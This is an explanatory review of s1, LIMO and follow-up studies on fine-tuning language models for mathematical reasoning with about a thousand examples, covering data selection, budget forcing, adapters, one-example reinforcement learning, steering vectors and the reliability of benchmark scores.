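# Thousand-example reasoning fine-tuning and the claim that values are uniquely cheap to instill

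## What did s1 and LIMO do with a thousand examples?

s1 and LIMO are two language models from early 2025 that solve competition mathematics problems. Both teams started from the same openly downloadable model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had already put it through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and had tuned it to follow instructions. The two teams added a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Each example paired a hard question with a reasoning trace: a long written solution that checks itself and changes direction along the way. s1 used 1,000 of these, LIMO 817.

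The numbers surprised people because OpenAI and DeepSeek had recently used large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) to train their reasoning models. RL rewards a model for results rather than showing it what to imitate. OpenAI credited it for o1, a model presented in September 2024 that does far better on hard problems because it writes at length before it answers. The Chinese lab DeepSeek then matched o1 with its R1 model, using RL with millions of samples and several training stages. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to train a model that reasons well and improves when it thinks for longer.

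s1 and LIMO both used AIME24 as their main test. It consists of the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a model gets one try at each problem, a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and several of the differences below amount to only one or two problems.

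### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The s1 team collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMATH, a large collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included science olympiad questions, AIME papers from 1983 to 2021, law and logic questions from American admissions tests, and 999 crossword puzzles. Two small sets were new, one with 182 questions from the probability section of Stanford's qualifying exam for statistics PhD students and one with 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms ask job candidates. The team had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for every question. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and the stronger model, here Gemini, is called the teacher. The team dropped questions whose wording overlapped with the test questions.

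The team then applied three filters. The quality filter removed questions on which the Gemini service had returned errors, then questions with formatting faults such as references to missing images, which left 51,581. For the difficulty filter, two Qwen models tried every question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers, and the team removed every question that either model solved, which left 24,496. The team went on to train the larger of the two Qwen models, so apart from a few hundred questions that were selected another way, s1 learned from problems its starting model had failed.

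To make the set diverse, the team had Claude sort the questions by subject using the American Mathematical Society's classification, which centres on mathematics but also covers other sciences such as biology and physics. The team then repeatedly drew a subject at random and a question from that subject, strongly favouring long traces, until the set was full. It included another 384 questions without random selection because it trusted their sources. These were AIME and graduate-level science questions that Gemini had answered correctly, plus questions with long, correct solutions from a standard set of competition problems.

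The result, s1K, spans 50 subject areas. Geometry has the most questions, with 109, followed by number theory with 98, but there are also 41 on biology and 32 on quantum theory. The set contains 4.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 4,700 per example, so the typical example is a rather long document.

A later Claude model graded only 53.6% of the answers in s1K as correct. The team deliberately kept the wrong ones because it wanted to capture the reasoning process more than correct results. The errors are probably not spread evenly. The 384 trusted questions needed correct solutions to be included, so if the two rounds of grading agree, only about 150 of the other 616 traces end in the right answer. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral dissertation by an s1 lead author, takes the low share of correct answers as a sign that fine-tuning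 taught patterns of reasoning and not correct answers. That reading seems fair, although it leaves open how much the errors hurt performance. A second version of the dataset has a higher share of correct answers and gives better scores, but it also uses a different teacher, so the improvement can't be credited to correctness alone.

Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model went through the thousand examples five times, and only the traces and answers, not the questions, counted towards the training signal.

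The score on AIME24 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from eight of the 30 problems to fifteen. Scores also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored lower than s1 on AIME24, with 44.6%, but much higher on GPQA Diamond, with 73.3%. The teacher, Gemini, scored 60.0% on AIME24 when the team typed the problems into its web page by hand. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a model of the same size as s1 on 800,000 examples and reported 72.6% on AIME24. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether a thousand examples could achieve that score.

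### Budget forcing, and what longer thinking adds

s1 writes its trace, then a marker that closes the thinking stage, then its answer. Budget forcing is the team's name for interfering with that marker while the model is running; it changes nothing in the model itself. To cut the thinking short, the software inserts the marker early, sometimes with the words "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from whatever it has written so far. To make the thinking longer, the software blocks the marker and inserts the word "Wait", and the model carries on from there.

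The paper illustrates this with the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". s1 goes through the word letter by letter, skips one of the two neighbouring r's near the end, and arrives at 2. Left alone, it would stop there. With the marker blocked and "Wait" in its place, the continuation returns to the question, spells the word out again, finds three r's and gives 3 as the final answer. (It puts the first answer down to a quick reading of the word, which is not quite what went wrong.)

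Inserting "Wait" four times raised the AIME24 score from 50.0% to 56.7%. Inserting it once or twice gave 53.3%, and the score had levelled off by six insertions. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word may matter less than its fame suggests. With two insertions each, "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word left the score at 50.0%, while with "Wait" the model solved one more problem.

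Of the 30 points between the starting model and the best s1 score, 23.3 came with training and 6.7 with budget forcing, or seven problems and two. The 23.3 points also include the effect of longer thinking, because training made the model write thousands of tokens before it answers. The starting model might have done as well with the same amount of computation. To test this, the team sampled 64 answers per question from the starting Qwen model and took the most common one, which still scored below s1. But voting among many answers uses computation differently from writing one long solution, so the test rules out only one way the starting model might have matched s1.

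There is also good evidence that length alone does not help. In one experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues capped training examples at 4,096 tokens, which cut off the end of 74% of them. The resulting model averaged 20,721 thinking tokens per AIME24 problem and scored 30.0%, while a model trained on the complete examples averaged 6,984 and scored 50.0%. Their explanation is that the first model kept going because the traces it was trained on rarely reached an answer. In another experiment, they sampled from s1 repeatedly until a solution was under a set length, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that the short solutions were on the right track from the start, while the long ones had gone wrong and were backtracking.

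Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, class budget forcing with the methods that put all extra effort into a single line of reasoning. Such methods are simple to run, but they have no alternative line to fall back on, so an early misconception persists unless the model corrects it later in the same text. A second look catches a slip like a skipped letter, but it may not catch a wrong approach to a geometry problem.

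### Which thousand matters

To test whether the filtering mattered, the team trained the same starting model on three other sets of a thousand traces and on the full pool, capping thinking at about 30,000 tokens in each case. It also computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference from s1K by resampling the results 10,000 times.

The model fine-tuned on s1K scored 50.0% on AIME24, compared with 36.7% for one fine-tuned on a random thousand examples. A thousand examples spread evenly over subject areas, without regard to difficulty, led to a score of 26.7%, the same as before fine-tuning. The interval for the difference between that score and s1K's runs from −40.0 to −10.0 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. For the thousand longest traces, the interval for the difference from s1K runs from −36.7 to 0.0 points, which also suggests a lower score but does not quite exclude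 a tie.

The gaps are much smaller on the other two tests. On MATH500, s1K scored 93.0%, against 90.6% for the random set, 91.2% for the diverse set and 90.4% for the longest traces. Only the longest traces have an interval for the difference from s1K that lies wholly below zero (−5.0 to −0.2). The starting model scored 84.0%, so even the random set produced most of the improvement. On GPQA Diamond, the longest traces did slightly better than s1K, 59.6% to 57.6% (−5.1 to 10.1), while the random set scored 52.0% (−12.6 to 2.5) and the diverse set 54.6% (−10.1 to 5.1). Careful selection seems to have helped mainly on the hardest mathematics.

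Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME24 and took 394 chip-hours instead of seven. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the full pool offers no substantial gain, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. The interval for the difference runs from −13.3 to +20.0 points, so with 30 problems the experiment could have missed a large advantage for the bigger set. The interval on MATH500 is much tighter, from −2.6 to 2.2, but both models score above 92% there, which leaves little room for them to differ.

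The choice of teacher model mattered a good deal. A week after releasing s1, the team released s1.1, trained on the same thousand questions with new traces from DeepSeek's R1, 63.0% of which were correct. Without budget forcing, s1.1 scored 56.7% on AIME24. On the 2025 exam, which was too recent to have shaped either team's choices, it scored 50.0%, compared with 26.7% for s1. Inserting "Wait" did not improve s1.1's score on either exam. Traces from Claude 3.7 worked less well than those from R1.

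### LIMO: 817 problems out of tens of millions

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came out within days of s1. The name abbreviates "less is more", and the group, centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, selected its data even more strictly. The first version of the dataset kept 817 problems out of tens of millions. Human experts, R1 and several other models, including the starting model itself, supplied candidate solutions, and the team kept only those with the correct answer. The whole team then read the remaining solutions together and decided that the good ones shared a clear structure with more detail at the difficult steps, explanations that build up gradually, and very frequent checking. They used fixed rules and a language model's judgement to pick the best solution for each problem.

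A revised paper with a new dataset of 800 examples followed on July 30, 2025, according to GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page. It describes a more mechanical selection. A small mathematics model tried each problem four times, and the team discarded whatever it solved. A stronger model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, then made 32 attempts at each remaining problem, and only those it solved one to three times stayed in. That left 2,125 problems that were very hard but not hopeless. (All this screening costs something too, which a count of examples leaves out.)

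Three models then wrote solutions, and a formula ranked the solutions. Length made up 30% of the score, tentative words such as "perhaps" and "might" 25%, connectives such as "therefore" and "since" another 25%, and checking words such as "verify" the remaining 20%. The formula favors text that looks like careful deliberation and doesn't measure how good the mathematics is. The 800 solutions it ranked highest still trained a better model than the 817 hand-curated ones had.

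The first version scored 57.1% on AIME24, against 16.5% for the starting model, and 94.8% on MATH500, against 79.4%. Ye and colleagues tested it on ten benchmarks. Seven differ from the training material in some way. Four of those are in Chinese, and the team reports that the 817 training examples included no Chinese problems. The Chinese scores rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on the high-school mathematics league, from 48.2% to 73.4% on graduate-school entrance exams, from 56.7% to 76.2% on elementary-school problems, and from 72.1% to 81.0% on the national college entrance exam. The smallest gain was on Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, from 41.2% to 44.9%. The average over all ten benchmarks rose from 49.9% to 72.8%.

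The 817 problems seem too few to have supplied the content for all of these tests. A general change in how the model approaches problems is a more plausible explanation, and it would carry over to another language. The later version scored 63.3% on AIME24, 95.6% on MATH500 and 78.1% on average. However, its pool of candidate problems included Chinese school and university exam papers, so its higher scores on the Chinese tests are weaker evidence of transfer.

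### Less, or better?

For comparison, the LIMO team fine-tuned the same starting model on two much larger public datasets. One version, trained on 100,000 random problems from NuminaMath, scored 6.5% on AIME24 and 32.3% on average, well below the model's scores before fine-tuning. The other, trained on OpenThoughts, which has 114,000 examples with solutions from R1, scored 50.2% on AIME24 and 58.3% on average. Ye and colleagues attribute the NuminaMath result to uncurated solutions and, more tentatively, the OpenThoughts result to unfocused problem selection.

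These comparisons do not show that more data hurts. The NuminaMath solutions are a different kind of text from LIMO's long traces, so that comparison changed both the amount and the kind of data. The model trained on OpenThoughts solved half of AIME24 but only 39.0% of the elementary-school problems, down from 56.7% before fine-tuning. A fault in training or formatting could explain this odd pattern as easily as too many examples could. The s1 experiment is better controlled, because its 59,000 examples and its thousand came from the same pool and the same teacher, and the larger set did no harm.

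Two smaller LIMO experiments test more directly what makes an example useful. In one, LIMO sorted solutions to 500 of its problems into five levels of quality and trained a model on each level. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME24 and 12 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained on the worst. But the models also differed in how much they wrote. Those trained on the two lowest levels averaged 230 and 445 tokens per response, while those trained on the top three averaged around 5,000, with "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" among their most frequent words. Much of what LIMO calls quality may be the difference between short solutions and long, self-checking ones.

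The other experiment kept the teacher constant and changed the problems. R1 wrote solutions to 500 easy competition problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from past AIME papers. The model trained on the AIME set scored highest on AIME24, with 51.5%. The team describes this as a 16% improvement from the choice of problems alone. If that means 16 points over the easy set, then 500 easy problems with good solutions had raised the model's score from 16.5% to about 35%. Some of the AIME set's advantage may come from familiarity with that style of question, though the model trained on it also scored highest on MATH500, with 91.2%.

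Based on these results, Ye and colleagues propose the LIMO hypothesis, which holds that sophisticated reasoning can emerge from very few well-designed demonstrations if pretraining has covered the field thoroughly. The number needed would then depend on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples work as "cognitive templates", not on how complex the task is. The two experiments on solutions and problems bear on the claim about examples. For the claim about knowledge, the team relies on a test in which an older base model did far worse with the same data.

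### One starting model, two scores

The two papers report different scores for the same model before fine-tuning, with a ten-point gap on AIME24.

| Model | Examples | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, as scored by Muennighoff and colleagues | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, no budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
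| s1.1, no budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| Starting model, as scored by Ye and colleagues | none | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| LIMO, later version | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% | 70.7% |

Part of the reason is that the teams scored their models differently. The s1 team took one answer per problem, with the model choosing the most likely next token at each step. The LIMO team sampled 16 answers per AIME24 problem with some randomness and averaged the scores. But on MATH500 both teams took a single answer without randomness, and their scores still differed by almost five points, so something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt or the grading.

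Scores like these are also less stable than they look. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the same model with the same settings can score differently when the questions are processed in batches of a different size. A tiny numerical difference can change one token, which can lead to a different answer thousands of tokens later. Their paper reports two AIME24 scores for DeepSeek's model trained on 800,000 examples, 72.6% in the main comparison and 58.3% in an appendix.

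This makes the size of the improvement a poor way to compare the projects. LIMO gained 40.6 points and s1 gained 23.3 from training, but LIMO's gain would be 30.4 if measured from the s1 team's baseline. Once s1.1 had R1 as its teacher too, it scored 56.7% on AIME24, almost the same as LIMO's 57.1%. The later LIMO paper uses only four answers per AIME24 problem instead of 16, yet it reports the same 16.5% for the starting model, a score that four answers to each of 30 problems cannot produce. The team seems to have reused the old baseline, so some of LIMO's rise from 57.1% to 63.3% may come from the change in measurement.

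None of this puts the main finding in doubt. Two teams using different problems and filters both saw AIME24 scores rise by more than 20 points after training on a thousand examples or fewer. The scores themselves are no longer exceptional. OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 83.8% on AIME24 by early 2025, and by late 2026 the leading systems were proving long-open conjectures in research mathematics.

### How the two teams compare their results with LIMA

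Both papers refer to LIMA, a 2023 project in which Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained language model into a helpful assistant with 1,000 example responses. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format or style.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a thousand examples have such an effect because pretraining had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning. They say fine-tuning "just activates" the ability, and they call this explanation similar to LIMA's hypothesis. It is a conjecture, and they did not design their experiments to test it.

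Ye and colleagues center their paper on a comparison with LIMA, which had shown that a little data is enough to align a model with users' preferences. But most researchers believed that reasoning needed vastly more data, and it was uncertain whether LIMA's finding would apply to tasks that demand so much computation. Ye and colleagues argue that it does, because of two recent changes. Newer models are pretrained on far more mathematics, and they can now write at length before answering, which gives them room to apply what they have learned.

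A year later Yang put the point much more strongly in the dissertation. If a thousand examples are enough to bring out strong reasoning, Yang argues, the ability must already have been in the pretrained model, and no later training can bring out what pretraining never supplied. The s1 results fit that view but do not establish it. A small dataset could also teach the model something new, if it is simple enough and builds on what the model already has. The habit of checking its work before answering might be an example.

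Neither paper discusses values. Both extend a finding about an assistant's manner to a skill, and focus on how little data the skill requires. Neither team infers that its results count against the asymmetry claim, the idea that values can be instilled with much less data or effort than capabilities. That inference goes beyond what the papers claim.

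## Why can so few examples be enough?

The examples may bring out an ability the model already has. This elicitation account underlies the LIMO hypothesis. Ye and colleagues also treat large-scale RL as a special case of elicitation, one that uses a lot of compute to search for the kind of reasoning trace a careful curator can supply directly.

The alternative is acquisition, in which the model learns to do something it could not do before. A small dataset may be enough for that too, just as someone who is good at algebra can learn calculus quickly without having known it all along. Both accounts predict that a well-prepared model needs few examples. Telling them apart requires showing either that the model has the ability without the training, or that the training contained too little information to teach it.

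### The same examples on a weaker model

To test the role of pretraining, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 817 examples. The models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on better data, particularly in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% on AIME24 and 94.8% on MATH500, while Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% and 60.4%.

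Comparing final scores can be misleading here, because the older model presumably started lower. On AIME24, Qwen2.5 still clearly improved more. It gained about 40 points, while the older model ended at 10.0% and so gained at most ten. On MATH500, however, the older model may have gained as much as Qwen2.5, which rose by about 15 points.

So the examples' effect depends on what the model learned in pretraining, but the experiment doesn't establish that they elicited an existing ability. Better pretraining may have given Qwen2.5 a hidden ability to solve contest problems, which would be elicitation, or it may only have taught it the algebra and number theory that made the ability easy to learn.

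*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examined what a starting model needs by comparing Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model of similar size. Both were trained on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) The models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of RL, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Even before RL, Qwen was much more likely to check its results and abandon a failing approach. RL can only strengthen behavior that sometimes appears in successful attempts, so in Llama it had little of this behavior to strengthen.

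The team then gave Llama these habits in two ways. One was a small round of SFT on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to include backtracking and similar moves. RL then brought Llama to Qwen's level. Training on only wrong solutions worked just as well, provided they contained the right moves. Placeholder text of the same length left Llama at only 30% to 35%.

The team also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, selected for these habits and rewritten as questions with worked solutions. Llama again matched Qwen after RL. Training on an equal amount of mathematical text without the habits made little difference.

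These experiments are more informative than the comparison of two Qwen models because the team changed the supposed cause directly and kept the rest the same. But their support for elicitation is not clear-cut. Llama rarely backtracked until training on a small dataset made it do so regularly. It may already have had the habit, or it may have learned it from the dataset. In either case, the dataset supplied a way of working through problems rather than the arithmetic needed to solve them.

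### Traces with the mathematics spoiled

If the examples mainly teach a way of working, errors in their content should do limited harm. The s1 results hint at this, since almost half of the traces in s1K end in a wrong answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested it by damaging traces on purpose. They took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each of several damaged versions. s1 and LIMO started from the same model, but each used less than a quarter as many examples.

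| Traces used for training | AIME24 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 36.7% | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 33.3% | 63.0% |
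| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7% | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, written-up solution kept | 13.3% | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that content has minimal impact, which overstates their result a little. Training on wrong answers lowered the average score by only 3.2 points, but training on correct traces had raised it by only 9.6, so a third of the gain disappeared. The scores are also noisy. Models averaged 62.3% after 20% of the sentences with words like "wait" were removed and 65.9% after 50% were removed, and it is hard to see why removing fewer would do more harm.

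Order still clearly mattered, since shuffling all the steps eliminated the average gain even though each step was intact. Sounding thoughtful was not enough either. A model trained with two-thirds of the steps deleted wrote nine times as much as the starting model and used words like "wait" 45 times as often, but it averaged only 53.5%.

The random-digit experiment is the best evidence of latent knowledge in this set. Replacing 70% of a trace's digits fills it with false sums, so a model that learned its arithmetic from such traces would get worse. The model trained on them improved by 5.3 points, so its arithmetic must have come from the starting model. But the model trained on traces with entirely random digits could solve almost nothing.

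The same reasoning does not extend to the order of the steps. The model clearly picks up from the examples how a self-correcting solution should unfold, but the examples may be either drawing out a pattern it had already learned or teaching it a new one.

### Small adapters and very small ones

Another way to look for latent ability is to measure how much of the model has to change. Fine-tuning normally adjusts all of a model's parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that training adjusts while the original parameters stay fixed. In LoRA, a common kind of adapter, a layer's grid of weights W becomes W + AB, where A is a tall, narrow grid and B is a short, wide one. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single column and B is a single row. For a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, training then adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

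Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter on the s1.1 dataset. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model itself, but it recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on a version of AIME24 without figures, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond. On that version of AIME24, the starting model scored 23.3%, the model with the adapter 50.0% and the fully fine-tuned model 60.0%. Some parts of the adapter respond to recognizable features of the text, and one responds consistently to the word "Wait".

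In a model with 32 billion parameters, an adapter with 0.03% as many still has almost ten million trainable parameters, or about one for every token in the training set. An adapter of that size could store a good deal of new material, so its success is consistent with the elicitation account but doesn't prove it.

A comparison by Li and colleagues is somewhat more informative. Earlier research had found that LoRA does much worse than full fine-tuning when a task demands new knowledge. Li and colleagues found no such shortfall when they used larger adapters and 7,000 reasoning traces. The LoRA model scored 40.0% on AIME24, compared with 33.3% for full fine-tuning, and 56.6% on a programming test, compared with 57.5%.

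*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter with only thirteen trained numbers. They take up 26 bytes, too little for storage to be a plausible explanation of what fine-tuning does. The method takes the directions that already dominate each layer and fixes in advance a set of random ways to recombine them. Training sets only the strength of each recombination, and many layers share the same strengths.

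RL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91%. That gain may be inflated, because another comparison in the paper uses other researchers' baseline of 88.2% for the untrained model. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. After RL on competition problems, the thirteen-parameter version's score rose from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500 and from 3.3% to 16.0% on AIME24. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised the scores to 78.2% and 20.0%.

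Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold the methods of competition mathematics, and the random recombinations contain no mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

This result doesn't apply directly to s1 and LIMO, which used SFT. With SFT, training thirteen parameters raised the GSM8K score to only 83%, and the team estimates that SFT needs changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. Their explanation is that a model under SFT has to imitate every word of an example, relevant or not, while a model under RL learns only which of its own attempts succeeded.

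The starting model also matters. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, some of the gain from training so few parameters could come from familiarity with the test material.

### RL with one example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the data instead of the parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single geometry problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as they got with a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

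Another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, worked about as well. It is not hard. Before training, the model usually got every step right up to the final cube root. The recorded answer is even slightly off, at 12.8 when the true value is close to 12.7. (The economy is in data, not in computation. The model made 1,024 attempts at its one problem in every training step, so a thousand steps took about a million attempts.)

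A model can't learn number theory or probability from a problem about wind, yet training on it improved scores in every area of MATH500. Late in training, the model's work on the wind problem degenerated into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculation, but the model still solved 74% of the test. These results show that the model already had ability it wasn't using.

Wang and colleagues found, however, that much of the improvement, from some single examples and from the full dataset alike, comes from fixing the format of the model's answers. On one test question the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never reached an answer. When they trained the model with no reward for correct answers, keeping only a term that encourages varied output, its MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%. More than 27 of the roughly 38 points therefore required no information about which answers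 were right. The wind problem did improve the model beyond fixing its format. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less from that problem, rising from 40.8% to 45.8%, but the full set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that RL with one example works only where the model already suits the task. Qwen2.5-7B reached 65.2% on MATH500 with one example and 71.0% with the full dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also gained a lot from one example, on two kinds of logic task that suited it. The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen or to mathematics, but it does depend on what the model could nearly do beforehand.

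### Asking the untrained model many times

A more direct test gives the model many attempts at each problem without further training. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 2% and the second scores 60%. With a hundred attempts, the first scores about 87%, while the second still scores 60%.

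Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using several model families and RL methods. The RL-trained models did better when given few attempts, but the base models did better when given many. The RL-trained models' solutions were also within the range of what the base models already produce, judging by how likely the base models were to write them. Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL-trained models' reasoning ability comes from their base models and does not exceed theirs.

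A high pass@k score on AIME can partly reflect lucky guesses. AIME has only a thousand possible answers, so a program making a thousand random guesses per problem would get about 63% of problems right. Luck is a much less likely explanation on programming tasks, where a solution has to run correctly, and the crossover appears there too.

It is also debatable what counts as having an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Taking the most common answer doesn't fully solve this, since s1's starting model still scored below s1 with that method. Repeated sampling shows that a model can produce a correct solution, but much of what people mean by learning a skill is going from rare success to reliable success.

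Researchers still dispute whether RL is confined to what the base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can go beyond this when it follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues also report that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher and extend what the model can solve. That finding matters more for s1 and LIMO, because s1 learned by distillation and LIMO largely did too.

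### What steering recovers, and what it doesn't

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes, to push it towards some behavior without changing its parameters. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a single trained vector at one layer can recover a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning, and this works at many layers.

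A model can also have part of what a behavior requires without being able to use it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector computed from a base model's activations. Adding this vector triggered backtracking in the reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model, but not in the base model itself. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model a new use for an existing internal pattern, which is partly elicitation and partly acquisition.

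Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering to separate the ability to carry out a reasoning step from the judgement of when to take it. They sorted sentences written by reasoning models into a few kinds of step and, for each kind, searched for a vector that makes the base model produce it. The base model then wrote solutions while a reasoning model determined which vector to add and when.

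In a 2026 revision of the paper, the team tested this hybrid on three sets of mathematics problems. For four models that had learned to reason through RL, it recovered on average about 76% of their gain over the base models. In the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, the base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, the hybrid 95.5% and the RL-trained model 97.2%. Steering affected only about 12% of the hybrid's tokens in that test. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model alone.

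This is strong evidence that base models can already carry out the steps. A trained reasoning model chose when to take each step, though, so the result isn't evidence that base models can make those choices.

The hybrid recovered much less for distilled models. In the revised version of the paper, recovery averaged only about 11% across five models, four of them distilled from R1 and one trained with SFT followed by RL. For the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, steering raised the base model's MATH500 score from 61.0% to 66.4%, while the distilled model scored 97.5%. The first version had reported high recovery for several distilled models and treated them as further support for latent ability. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use the steps it knows, while imitating a teacher also changes the steps themselves.

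Together with Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation, this is the best evidence that training on traces adds ability, but it is not conclusive. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that weak steering vectors could explain the low recovery. Recovery was also higher for larger distilled models, perhaps because larger base models already have more of the abilities shown in the teacher's traces, and s1 and LIMO both started from a fairly large base model.

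DeepSeek's distilled models were also trained on hundreds of times more examples than s1 and LIMO. Ward and colleagues think models trained on the s1.1 data probably lack some of the internal circuits that larger datasets produce. If they are right, elicitation explains more of s1's and LIMO's performance than of the distilled models', even though all of them learned by imitation.

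## What does a thousand examples fail to teach?

If s1 and LIMO mostly brought out ability that their starting model already had, a thousand examples should stop helping on problems beyond that ability. Finding that limit requires measuring more carefully than either team did, because a lucky score on a test of 30 problems can easily look like improvement. Other researchers have since re-scored the models, and the main result held up.

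### Do the scores hold up?

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on AIME24 and two other tests, changing only the random seed, which fixes a model's random choices as it writes. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small tests. The upper figure is probably the gap between a good run and a bad one, since a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on a 30-problem test would have a standard deviation of only about 9 points. For one small DeepSeek model, their detailed results imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for a single run and 2 points for an average of ten runs.

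Changing how much randomness the model uses also affected scores, by up to 15 points, and moving the same model to different hardware changed them by up to 8. One model scored 19.3% and then 23.0% on AIME24 on the same chips with the same software. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) describes similar swings for DeepSeek's distilled models and for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained with RL.

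Hochlehnert and colleagues then scored many published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam. On AIME24, s1.1 scored 61.3% and LIMO 57.8%, slightly above what their own teams had reported, while the starting model scored 15.7%. On AIME25, s1.1 scored 49.0%, LIMO 46.3% and the starting model 13.0%. These gains of 33 to 46 points are far too large to be noise.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, averaged eight attempts per problem and scored the original s1, trained on Gemini's traces, at 35.8% on AIME24. The s1 team had reported 50.0% without budget forcing. But Sun, Zhou and colleagues also scored the starting model lower, at 14.6% instead of 26.7%, so the gain from training was 21 points, close to the 23 that the s1 team found.

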